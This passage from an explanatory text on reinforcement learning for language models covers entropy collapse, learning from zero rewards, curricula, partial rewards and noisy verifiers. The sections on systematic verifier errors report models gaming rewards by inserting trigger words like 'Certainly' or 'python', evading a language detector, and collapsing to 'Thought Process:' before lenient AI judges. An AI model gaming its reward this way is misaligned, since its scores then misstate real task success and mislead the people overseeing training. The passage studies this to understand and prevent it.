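One explanation for the harm from overtraining early is that the network overfits its earliest data. Hussing and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They found that with many updates per step, the network's predictions of future reward grow far too large, and that normalising one of its layers allowed it to learn without resets. The harm is well established, but overfitting is at most part of the cause. These results apply less directly to a method that discards its attempts after each update.

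### Entropy collapse

The *entropy* of a policy measures how varied its choices are. For one choice it is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible action. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action, and 0.69 when it chooses equally between two actions. In *entropy collapse*, entropy falls rapidly towards zero during training, after which the learner rarely tries anything new.

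Some loss of entropy is expected, since a policy that has found the best action should take it. The loss becomes a problem if entropy runs out before the learner has found the better options. With two actions, reinforcing the one the policy already takes more than half the time lowers entropy, while reinforcing the rarer one raises it. Most early successes come from the model's usual choices, so entropy tends to fall from the start.

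Cui and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Without countermeasures, entropy dropped sharply early in training and the score levelled off as it ran out. They fitted the relationship

R = −a · e^H + b

where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, the score can rise no further than b − a. This is a description of training runs without intervention, and doesn't by itself prove that low entropy causes the plateau.

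One countermeasure helps rare tokens by loosening GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token at 1 per cent can rise only to about 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent can rise all the way to 100. DAPO (2025), a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent. In the F-GRPO experiments with groups of 8, DAPO scored 69.3 per cent on pass@256 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 64.1 for GRPO, but with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it scored 54.2, compared with 59.9 for GRPO. DAPO differs from GRPO in several other ways, so neither result isolates the effect of the higher limit.

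Plyusov and colleagues also compared several remedies directly on Qwen2.5-7B, again with groups of 8. The "other tasks" test instruction following, logic and science, which were not part of the training.

| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@1 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
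| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 | 16.4 | 57.9 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 37.8 | 69.5 | 18.7 | 59.9 |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the base model | 37.2 | 72.0 | 19.4 | 60.0 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 | 70.3 | 19.2 | 63.3 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 | 73.8 | 17.9 | 68.3 |

Differential smoothing, a 2025 method for keeping correct answers varied, preserved the most variety, and F-GRPO had the best single-try accuracy in mathematics. Every remedy raised pass@256 on both kinds of task, and none reduced single-try accuracy by more than a point. Much of the variety that plain GRPO loses can therefore be kept with little or no loss of accuracy. But on the tasks outside mathematics, every trained model remained below the base model over 256 tries.

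In mathematics, the lower learning rate recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained on pass@256, which suggests that most of F-GRPO's gain there came from smaller updates. On the other tasks it recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so F-GRPO's weighting of groups seems to matter more for skills that the model didn't practise in training.

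## What happens if the learner never succeeds at all?

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every attempt's advantage is zero. The weights don't change, so the next group comes from the same policy.

A low success rate also leaves most groups without a success, but the few that contain one still change the policy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes one training run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 updates and the model learned nothing. In another, a 32-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each of a set of hard competition problems, and about 70 per cent of its updates contained no success. Verma almost stopped that run, but the model was improving steadily.

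The average update to a step is proportional to q₁ − q₀, the success rate with the step minus the success rate without it. These rates can differ even when success is rare, but if success is impossible, both are zero and so is the average update. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because good and bad moves get the same penalty. Without a baseline, a batch of lost Pong games still changes the weights by making every move in those games less likely, but these changes average out to zero, so the policy drifts at random.

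### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each either up or down, and opens for only one combination. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a policy that sets every switch at random opens the lock once in that many attempts on average. If the attempts are made in groups of 64, only about one group in 16,384 contains a success and is useful for learning.

Nearly all the work comes before the first success. Suppose the learner follows Williams's rule without a baseline, with a learning rate of 1. The first success raises the probability of each right setting from 50 to 62 per cent, which raises the success rate to about 1 in 13,000. After the second success it is about 1 in 1,000, and after the third about 1 in 220. The learner therefore spends about 99 per cent of its attempts waiting for the first success. (A learning rate this high would be dangerous on a task where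 wrong steps sometimes succeed, but on this lock they never do.)

A better algorithm could not do much better, because however many combinations have failed, the untried ones are all still equally likely to be right. A learner that never repeated a combination would need about 524,000 attempts on average, which is only half as many. To improve on that, the learner needs information from a source other than this reward.

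### What the base model has to supply

A language model gets much of that information from the text it learned from before reinforcement learning. The base model must already assign some probability to good answers. This requirement is known as *coverage*, and Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) give a theory of it.

| Chance of the right setting at each switch | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
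| 80% | 87 |
| 60% | 27,000 |
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 30% | 29 billion |

Compared with guessing at random, a modest preference makes an otherwise impossible search easy if it favors the right setting and far harder if it favors the wrong one.

### How many failures show that success is impossible?

No number of failures can show that a model has no chance of solving a problem. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts still has a 28 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. After K failures and no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/K, because a model with that rate would fail K times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. For K = 128, that limit is 2.3 per cent. In the intervention-training experiment described earlier, the base model failed 334 problems 128 times each, then solved 40 of them just by trying again from the beginning.

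This matters for the robot-sorting puzzles of Sun and colleagues, where the base model also failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Across the 100 test problems, that would put the average success rate below about 0.023 per cent, but wouldn't show that it was zero. After training, the model solved nearly all of the problems. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures it could not carry out before. Other researchers think it only sharpens what the base model can already do. The practical gain is enormous in either case, but 128 failures per problem can't settle the dispute, because a procedure that the base model produces once in 100,000 attempts would give the same result.

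A softmax policy gives every token some probability, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero. But the sampling settings used in training can remove rare tokens altogether.

### Four methods that never got a first success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether better algorithms can train a model when none of its attempts succeed. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths through star-shaped graphs. In the hard version, ten branches lead from a central node, and each path has ten nodes, counting the centre. The model sees a list of the 90 links and must write out the path from the centre to a given end node. Only the exact path earns a reward.

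This task needs very little searching. A model that could follow links without mistakes would succeed one time in ten by choosing a branch at random. It could also work backwards from the end node, because each step back has only one option. The base model still failed every time.

Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
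- VinePPO, the restart method described earlier.
- Progress rewards, which add step scores based on restarts by a different model.
- Best-of-N training, which aims for at least one success in several attempts and so should encourage variety.

All four methods learned an easy version with three branches and three-node paths, which the base model already solved about 20 per cent of the time. None ever solved the hard version, even though Prakash and Buvanesh trained the two methods that use restarts for about five times as long as the others.

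Every restart in VinePPO failed, so every step score was zero. Progress rewards had the same problem at first, so Prakash and Buvanesh had two stronger models do the restarts. One solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs and the other about 85 per cent. About half or more of the step scores were now nonzero, but the learner still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the learner. Noise may also be a cause, because they used only three restarts from each point. If the true success rate were 85 per cent both before and after a step, the two estimates would still differ about half the time.

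Best-of-N training makes failed answers less likely, so it changes the weights even when every attempt fails. As with the lost Pong games, these changes average out to zero. With a weak penalty for drifting from the base model, the answers degenerated into repetition. A stronger penalty early in training kept the model stable, but it still never succeeded.

The sampling settings may have made a first success less likely. Prakash and Buvanesh used a temperature of 0.6, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and a cut-off that removes the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 0.1 per cent of the probability. If the model has to choose between two tokens and the right one has a probability of 1 per cent, that temperature lowers it to 0.05 per cent. If the cut-off is applied after the temperature, as is usual, it then removes the token, and no number of attempts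 can produce an answer that needs it. Sampling at a higher temperature would be an easy further test.

### Adding easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh then changed the training problems instead of the algorithm. They mixed the hard graphs with equal numbers of easier ones and trained with Dr. GRPO.

| Training graphs | Result on hard graphs |
|---|---|
| Hard only | Never solved |
| Hard, plus five branches with five-node paths | About 85% solved |
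| Five branches with five-node paths only | About 65% solved |
| Hard, plus two branches with five-node paths | No help |
| Hard, plus five branches with two-node paths | No help |
| Hard, plus all three easier kinds | Model learns to solve them |

After practising on medium-sized graphs, a model solved about 65 per cent of hard graphs without ever having trained on one. The hard graphs therefore contributed nothing to training until the model had learned the skill on other graphs.

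In the two mixtures that failed, the model could solve the easy graphs by a method that doesn't work on the hard ones. It learned to try only two branches before answering when the easy graphs had two branches, and to look up a single link when they had two-node paths. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

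Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which ones will help. Their test of this advice is limited, because the mixture of all three easier kinds included the medium-sized graphs they already knew would work. The test does show that the unhelpful graphs did no harm. All the experiments used one small model and one kind of puzzle.

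### How large can the gap between difficulties be?

We can use the lock to calculate the effect of practising on easier problems. Suppose the learner starts with a shorter lock that uses only the first few switches of the combination, then moves on to longer ones. For simplicity, suppose it remembers each setting perfectly after one success.

| Switches added at each stage | Stages | Average attempts in total |
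|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The number of attempts each stage takes depends on how many new switches it adds, so a stage that adds many switches accounts for most of the total, wherever it comes in the sequence. The shorter locks also have to use part of the long lock's combination, because practice on locks with unrelated combinations would not help.

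Real skills can carry over further than this. Knowing the first ten settings doesn't help a learner find the eleventh, but in the theory of Huang and colleagues, described earlier, short and long lists require the same skill, so each length can be a few times the previous one. In an experiment built to match the theory, they trained a small network to apply lists of operations in order. It learned lists of 5 quickly, but made little progress on lists of 15 or 45 when it trained on either length alone. When they mixed lengths of 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length led to progress on the next. When they mixed only 5 and 35, the success rate on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout.

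They found a similar pattern in multiplication with Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model than the one that had made no progress on 5-digit numbers. It learned to multiply 4-, 5- or 6-digit numbers when trained on any one of those lengths, and the skill extended to numbers of up to 9 digits. When trained on a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits, it learned the lengths in order. On a mixture of 4, 10 and 18 digits, it plateaued for a long time before making progress on 10 digits, and its accuracy on 18 digits stayed at zero. Whether a problem is too hard to learn therefore depends on the model and on the other problems in the training set.

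Intermediate tasks of similar difficulty can differ in how well they prepare a model for a target task. Sun and colleagues tried to prepare a model for puzzles that ask whether a robot's coloured tape contains a given sequence. They first trained it on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate kinds that were about equally hard. The model mastered the target puzzles almost completely after practising on puzzles about matching patterns, but its success rate stayed low when the intermediate puzzles instead involved treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers.

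### When lucky successes teach nothing

A learner can also succeed half the time and still learn almost nothing, if its successes are all luck. This happens with long problems in the task from *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model receives the links of two separate chains, each with n nodes, and a starting node on one of them. It writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns the reward if that chain contains the starting node, regardless of the route it took.

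The model has to write intermediate nodes because a transformer of fixed depth can't reliably name the right end of a long enough chain in a single step, which the paper proves given a standard conjecture in complexity theory. These nodes needn't follow the shortest route. A model that mostly stepped backwards, and only occasionally forwards, could take a very long time and still reach the right end. The paper proves that training on the outcome alone can still teach the model to go straight along the chain, one link at a time.

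Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to a distant node. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so it has a 50 per cent chance of success. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of a jump, the model avoids jumping in 59 per cent of 5-step attempts but only about 0.003 per cent of 100-step attempts. Its success rate on the 100-step problem is therefore within about 0.001 percentage points of 50 per cent, whatever it does between jumps, so the rewards contain almost no information about which steps are good.

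On short problems, stepping forward makes success noticeably more likely, partly because a direct route leaves fewer chances to jump. Training makes forward steps more likely, and makes backward steps and crossing to the other chain less likely. The model uses the same rule at every node, so what it learns near the end of a chain also works far from it.

The theorem makes the share of short problems explicit. Let c be the fraction of training problems that start within some fixed distance of the end. The probability of a forward step reaches at least 1 − ε, from every starting node, after a training time at most proportional to

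n² / (c · ε²)

Halving the share of short problems therefore doubles this limit, which may still be practical. If there are no short problems, and every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the time needed grows exponentially with n.

The proof uses exact gradients and a one-layer network simpler than a real transformer. It also assumes that all the other training problems start far from the end, though experiments suggest this isn't necessary. The base model must already step forward more often than backward, by some fixed margin. This is also a form of coverage, because the model must have a slight tendency towards the right method as well as some chance of getting the right answer.

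The paper's experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct used systems of equations in which each variable may depend on several others. On level 15, the hardest, the model scored 52.9 per cent after training on that level alone and 96.2 per cent after training on levels 1 to 15 in equal parts. Training on levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6 per cent without any practice on level 15. Training only on very simple problems did not work. The model scored 52.9 per cent without easy problems, so it already had plenty of successes, and these results support the argument about informative successes more than they show how to get a first success.

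### Rewarding partial success

Learning can also start if some failures earn more reward than others. Suppose the reward were the share of switches in the right position. Each right setting would then raise the reward by 0.05, while the other 19 switches would add random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.11. By the rule used earlier for counting attempts, about 76 attempts would be enough to judge a switch. The same attempts would serve for all 20 switches, so the search would take about 76 attempts instead of about a million.

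Sun and colleagues rewarded the model in this way, using the share of tests that its program passed. As described earlier, that reward wasn't enough on its own, because a program can pass many tests without following the right rule. For instance, one that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted. The partial reward brought the model close enough to produce an occasional full success, but the model mastered the puzzles only after they switched to a strict pass-or-fail reward, which favoured only complete solutions.

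They also tried to shorten the long plateau after the switch. Storing the model's successful answers and reusing them in later updates made the breakthrough happen sooner, but the model then took longer to converge. Showing the model its failed tests partway through an answer also helped, but made training less stable. Stored answers are useful only after the first success, so they can't replace the partial reward.

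Partial rewards don't always lead to full success. On a harder family of the same puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

Mathematics problems don't come with tests, but a trainer can break them into smaller questions. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepared a series of sub-questions for each problem and kept the answers hidden from the model. If the model solved a problem in fewer than half of its eight attempts, it tried again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Half of the reward depended on the share of sub-questions it answered correctly before its first mistake, so it couldn't gain by guessing later ones. It earned the other half only if the final answer and every sub-answer were right. With four sub-questions, getting the first three right and the fourth wrong would earn 0.375.

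They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems from each of two collections and tested it on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Average accuracy rose from 55.8 per cent with plain GRPO to 65.9 per cent with the sub-questions for one collection, and from 53.6 to 62.4 per cent for the other. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from problems the model had never solved, since the method also applied to problems with success rates of up to 50 per cent. The model also made a second set of attempts at those problems, which it did not do under plain GRPO.

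A partial reward helps only if earning it brings the learner closer to a full success. Verma warns against giving a small reward for putting the answer in the requested format, because a model that can't yet solve the problems can still learn to format its answers. The format score then rises to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Verma suggests rewarding the format only when the answer is right. This stops the model from earning reward for format alone, but a model with no right answers again gets zero reward on every attempt.

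## What happens if the reward is sometimes wrong?

Verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares answers as text may reject "0.5" because the reference solution says "1/2", and a short set of tests may accept a program that fails on inputs the tests leave out. Mistakes that strike at random mostly slow learning down. But if some habit of the learner's produces the same mistake every time, learning can stall or go backwards. (Even an accurate answer check can reward bad reasoning, which is a separate problem.)

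### Youden's J

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier rewards, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that earn the reward, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that do. *Youden's J* is the difference between them:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss, which rewards right and wrong answers at the same rate. If J is negative, wrong answers are rewarded at a higher rate than right ones.

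Suppose the errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. If a given step leads to a right answer with probability q₁, an attempt that takes the step earns the reward with probability

q₁ · TPR + (1 − q₁) · FPR = FPR + J · q₁

Without the step, the probability is FPR + J · q₀. The false positive rate cancels when we subtract one from the other, so the average update to the step's score under Williams's rule becomes

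α · p(1 − p) · J · (q₁ − q₀)

where p is the probability of taking the step. Random errors therefore multiply the average update to every step by the same number. If J is above zero, each step moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. At zero the policy only drifts, and below zero every average update points the wrong way.

Rad and colleagues derive the same threshold for GRPO, where the average advantage of right answers is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier gives, including the mistaken ones.

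### When most rewards go to wrong answers

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. With GRPO and large groups, a rewarded attempt gets an advantage of about +1.97 and an unrewarded one about −0.51. The totals for a thousand attempts are as follows.

| Answer | Attempts | Rewarded | Unrewarded | Total advantage from rewarded attempts | Total from unrewarded attempts | Net |
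|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 7 | 3 | +13.8 | −1.5 | +12.3 |
| Wrong | 990 | 198 | 792 | +389.9 | −402.2 | −12.3 |

Only 7 of the 205 rewarded attempts, or 3.4 per cent, are right. The average update still favours right answers, because wrong answers make up an even larger share of the unrewarded attempts.

A step that raises the success rate still raises the average reward, but the increase is much harder to detect. In the earlier example, it took about 44,000 attempts to confirm that a step raised the success rate from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. With this verifier, the same step raises the reward rate from 20.5 to 20.6 per cent, and confirming that takes about 2.6 million attempts. The measured effect is half as large, which quadruples the number of attempts needed, and the rewards given to wrong answers increase the variance, which multiplies that number by another 15.

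Rad and colleagues say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed. That is about right at a success rate of 50 per cent, but their equation gives a much larger slowdown when success is rare. At 1 per cent, the false positives raise σ from 0.10 to 0.40, so GRPO learns about eight times more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Raising the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent takes about 90 time units instead of 20, even with unlimited attempts per update.

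False positives cause most of this delay. At a 1 per cent success rate, a verifier that accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones slows GRPO tenfold. One that rejects half of the right answers and every wrong one has the same J of 0.5, but slows GRPO by only about 30 per cent.

### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used GRPO with 8 attempts per problem on about 10,000 problems, and flipped the test results at random to produce each error rate. They measured accuracy on 594 separate problems after 1,410 updates and averaged it over five runs. Before training, the model scored 12.8 per cent.

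| J | Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The equation also fits the two runs with a J of 0.3. At a success rate of 12.8 per cent, it predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives alone as with false positives alone, and the gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points respectively. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula favours the verifier with false positives alone. The early stage explains the difference better, since every model here still failed about four problems in five.

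The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest the true J may have been lower, because the training software also gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit.

They summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but a lower J takes longer to reach it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Under the theory, the claim also doesn't hold when training penalises drift from a reference model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. A lower J weakens that push, so the final accuracy is lower however long training lasts.

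### Errors that the model can trigger

A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Its rate can change during training because the policy may learn to produce that feature more or less often.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model, for 500 updates with DAPO, the variant of GRPO described earlier. A program could check the answers exactly, so they could add errors to the reward and still track true accuracy. The table gives single-try accuracy on 500 new problems, in per cent.

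| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
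| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That description fits Qwen, but OLMo was still 13.5 points short when half of its right answers were not rewarded.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words so that the language detector no longer classified its answers as English. Both then learned to do the sums, though later than usual. But a model can't work around a verifier that rejects every answer on some topic, because it gets no signal about that topic.

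Systematic false positives did much more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every wrong answer by about the 50th update. Nearly every attempt in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, to only those above the right answer or only those below it. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably trains the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

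### "Certainly" and "python"

The averaging argument explains why a trigger word spreads. An attempt that contains the word always earns the reward, while one without it does so with probability s, the model's success rate on ordinary attempts. Including the word therefore raises the chance of reward by 1 − s, which is positive unless ordinary attempts always succeed. Updates make the word more common until nearly every attempt contains it. Nearly every attempt then earns the reward, and the true accuracy depends on what the model usually writes along with the word.

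With "Certainly", the model wrote the word first and then worked through the sum as usual, so its accuracy levelled off. With "python", it wrote Python-like code, which it could not run, and then made up the output. Training rewarded this whole pattern, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The starting error rate did not predict the failure. A verifier that accepts every answer containing a rare word makes few errors at first, so its J starts close to one. But J averages over all wrong answers, and the verifier accepts the wrong answers that contain the word just as it accepts right ones.

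To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that attempts containing the trigger would get from a correct verifier. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, including these four.

| Phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
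|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The second and third usually appear in sound working, so accuracy stalled without collapsing. The last did no harm because the model stopped using it. Egashira and colleagues say this happened because correct answers didn't reinforce it. But the verifier always rewarded the phrase, so by the averaging argument it should have spread too. Perhaps the model learned the sums first, after which 1 − s was too small to matter.

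This explanation fits the results of a version of the "python" test in which the word earned a false reward only some of the time. If the code is nearly always wrong and the word earns a false reward half the time, using it earns an average reward of about 0.5. Ordinary working earns more once the model gets over half of its sums right. With a false reward rate of 50 per cent, training came close to the ideal curve. At 80 per cent, ordinary working earns more only at an accuracy that the models barely exceed even with a correct verifier. Training was much slower in that case, and Qwen's accuracy began to collapse before recovering.

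A model also has to produce a trigger before training can reinforce it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the reward error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

Using a correct verifier for one update in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half of the updates. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and combined it with correct working. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer, so the model learned only from the updates that used the correct verifier.

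### Tests with real gaps

Egashira and colleagues studied errors they had introduced themselves, while Chuyifei Zhang (not the Zhang of the credit assignment survey) studied errors in tests that researchers already use, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, rewarding it for passing either the original tests or the extra ones, with five runs of 400 updates each. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for harm before seeing any results.

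The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extra tests. On 292 other problems, however, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75, below the threshold of 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance.

This is good evidence that the gaps did little harm here. But both groups improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a sizeable part of the gain.

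Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48 per cent were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. Zhang initially estimated 69 per cent and lowered the figure after finding more of these faults, so a longer set of tests isn't automatically reliable.

The share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow during training. Zhang also found the same kinds of wrong output in samples from untrained models, and concluded that the weak tests let existing errors through without teaching the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models showed no growth over 800 updates, though a rise of four points in one of them could easily have gone undetected. The contrast with "python" makes sense because that word earned a reward on every problem. A wrong program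 that passes three particular tests is usually useless on the next problem, so the habit doesn't spread.

A check before training predicted where the errors would occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across problems, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false positives during training. On the problems the check flagged, 46 per cent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2 per cent on the rest.

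### Where the studies disagree

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including the three above. It concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency, and that the most harmful errors are false positives that the policy can find and reproduce.

The risk therefore depends on the type of verifier. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Language models acting as judges more often accept wrong answers, and some approve an answer containing only a colon. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against such a judge, and 94 per cent of its answers ended up as just the words "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

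Some studies seem to contradict each other because they tested different types of error. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive, but they had replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. The drop in performance grew from 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the references wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong. Unlike random errors, these reward mistakes that the model already tends to make.

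Other results fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of rewards, although J was still 0.4. False negatives can also lower a model's score, not just delay learning. In one comparison, a model trained with an ordinary answer checker scored 51.8, while one trained with the checker's wrongful rejections corrected scored 54.5.

Researchers also give conflicting advice on choosing a verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye recommend high *precision*, the share of rewarded answers that are right, while Rad and colleagues recommend a high J. The two measures can differ widely, as in the worked example, where the verifier had a precision of 3.4 per cent and a J of 0.5. For random errors, J determines the direction of learning. Precision is still a useful warning about noise, because it is low when false positives far outnumber the few real successes. Neither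 measure, taken before training, would have predicted the "python" collapse.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training.

### Why did random rewards work?

The heavy use of Qwen matters because a Qwen model has improved even with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave out rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

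A random reward has a J of zero, so it can't favour right answers on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. A token at 90 per cent can rise to 100 without reaching the limit, but the limit applies if it falls by more than a fifth. The limit can therefore cut off some of that token's falls but none of its rises. Over many random updates, tokens that are already common tend to become more common, whether or not they lead to right answers.

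This model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, a habit that happened to be useful because answers with code were more often right. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article, reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 under spurious rewards. A similar habit ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained with the "python" trigger, so such a habit does not always improve answers.

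Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. The model evidently already had much of the ability that random rewards brought out.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also tried random rewards and rewards for wrong answers only. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that Qwen couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

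*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and identifies layers of the network that it claims cause the switch from reasoning to recall. But it assumes a question was leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could instead have learned to reason better, so the paper assumes much of what it sets out to show.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that, under random rewards, the limit on updates mainly changes the policy's entropy and provides little useful signal. Gupta and Joshi report that it also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. Part of its evidence against memorisation is that it used training problems that don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But the model could still have memorised the test problems, and Gupta and Joshi regard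 the cause of the gains as unsettled.

Whichever explanation is right, the result is weak evidence that reward quality doesn't matter. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. In the coding experiment by Rad and colleagues, rewards with a J of zero added 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for correct ones. The MATH-500 result mainly shows that this model could gain over 20 points on this test without any information about which answers were right. The test is therefore a poor way to compare rewards, since most of the gain from correct rewards may not depend on that information either. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers include a run with random rewards for comparison, use more than one model family, and test on problems published after the model's training data ends.

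## Do models trained on final answers end up with correct reasons?

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a proof, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Training can still favour sound reasoning if it reaches the right answer more often. Whether training does so in practice breaks down into three questions with different answers.

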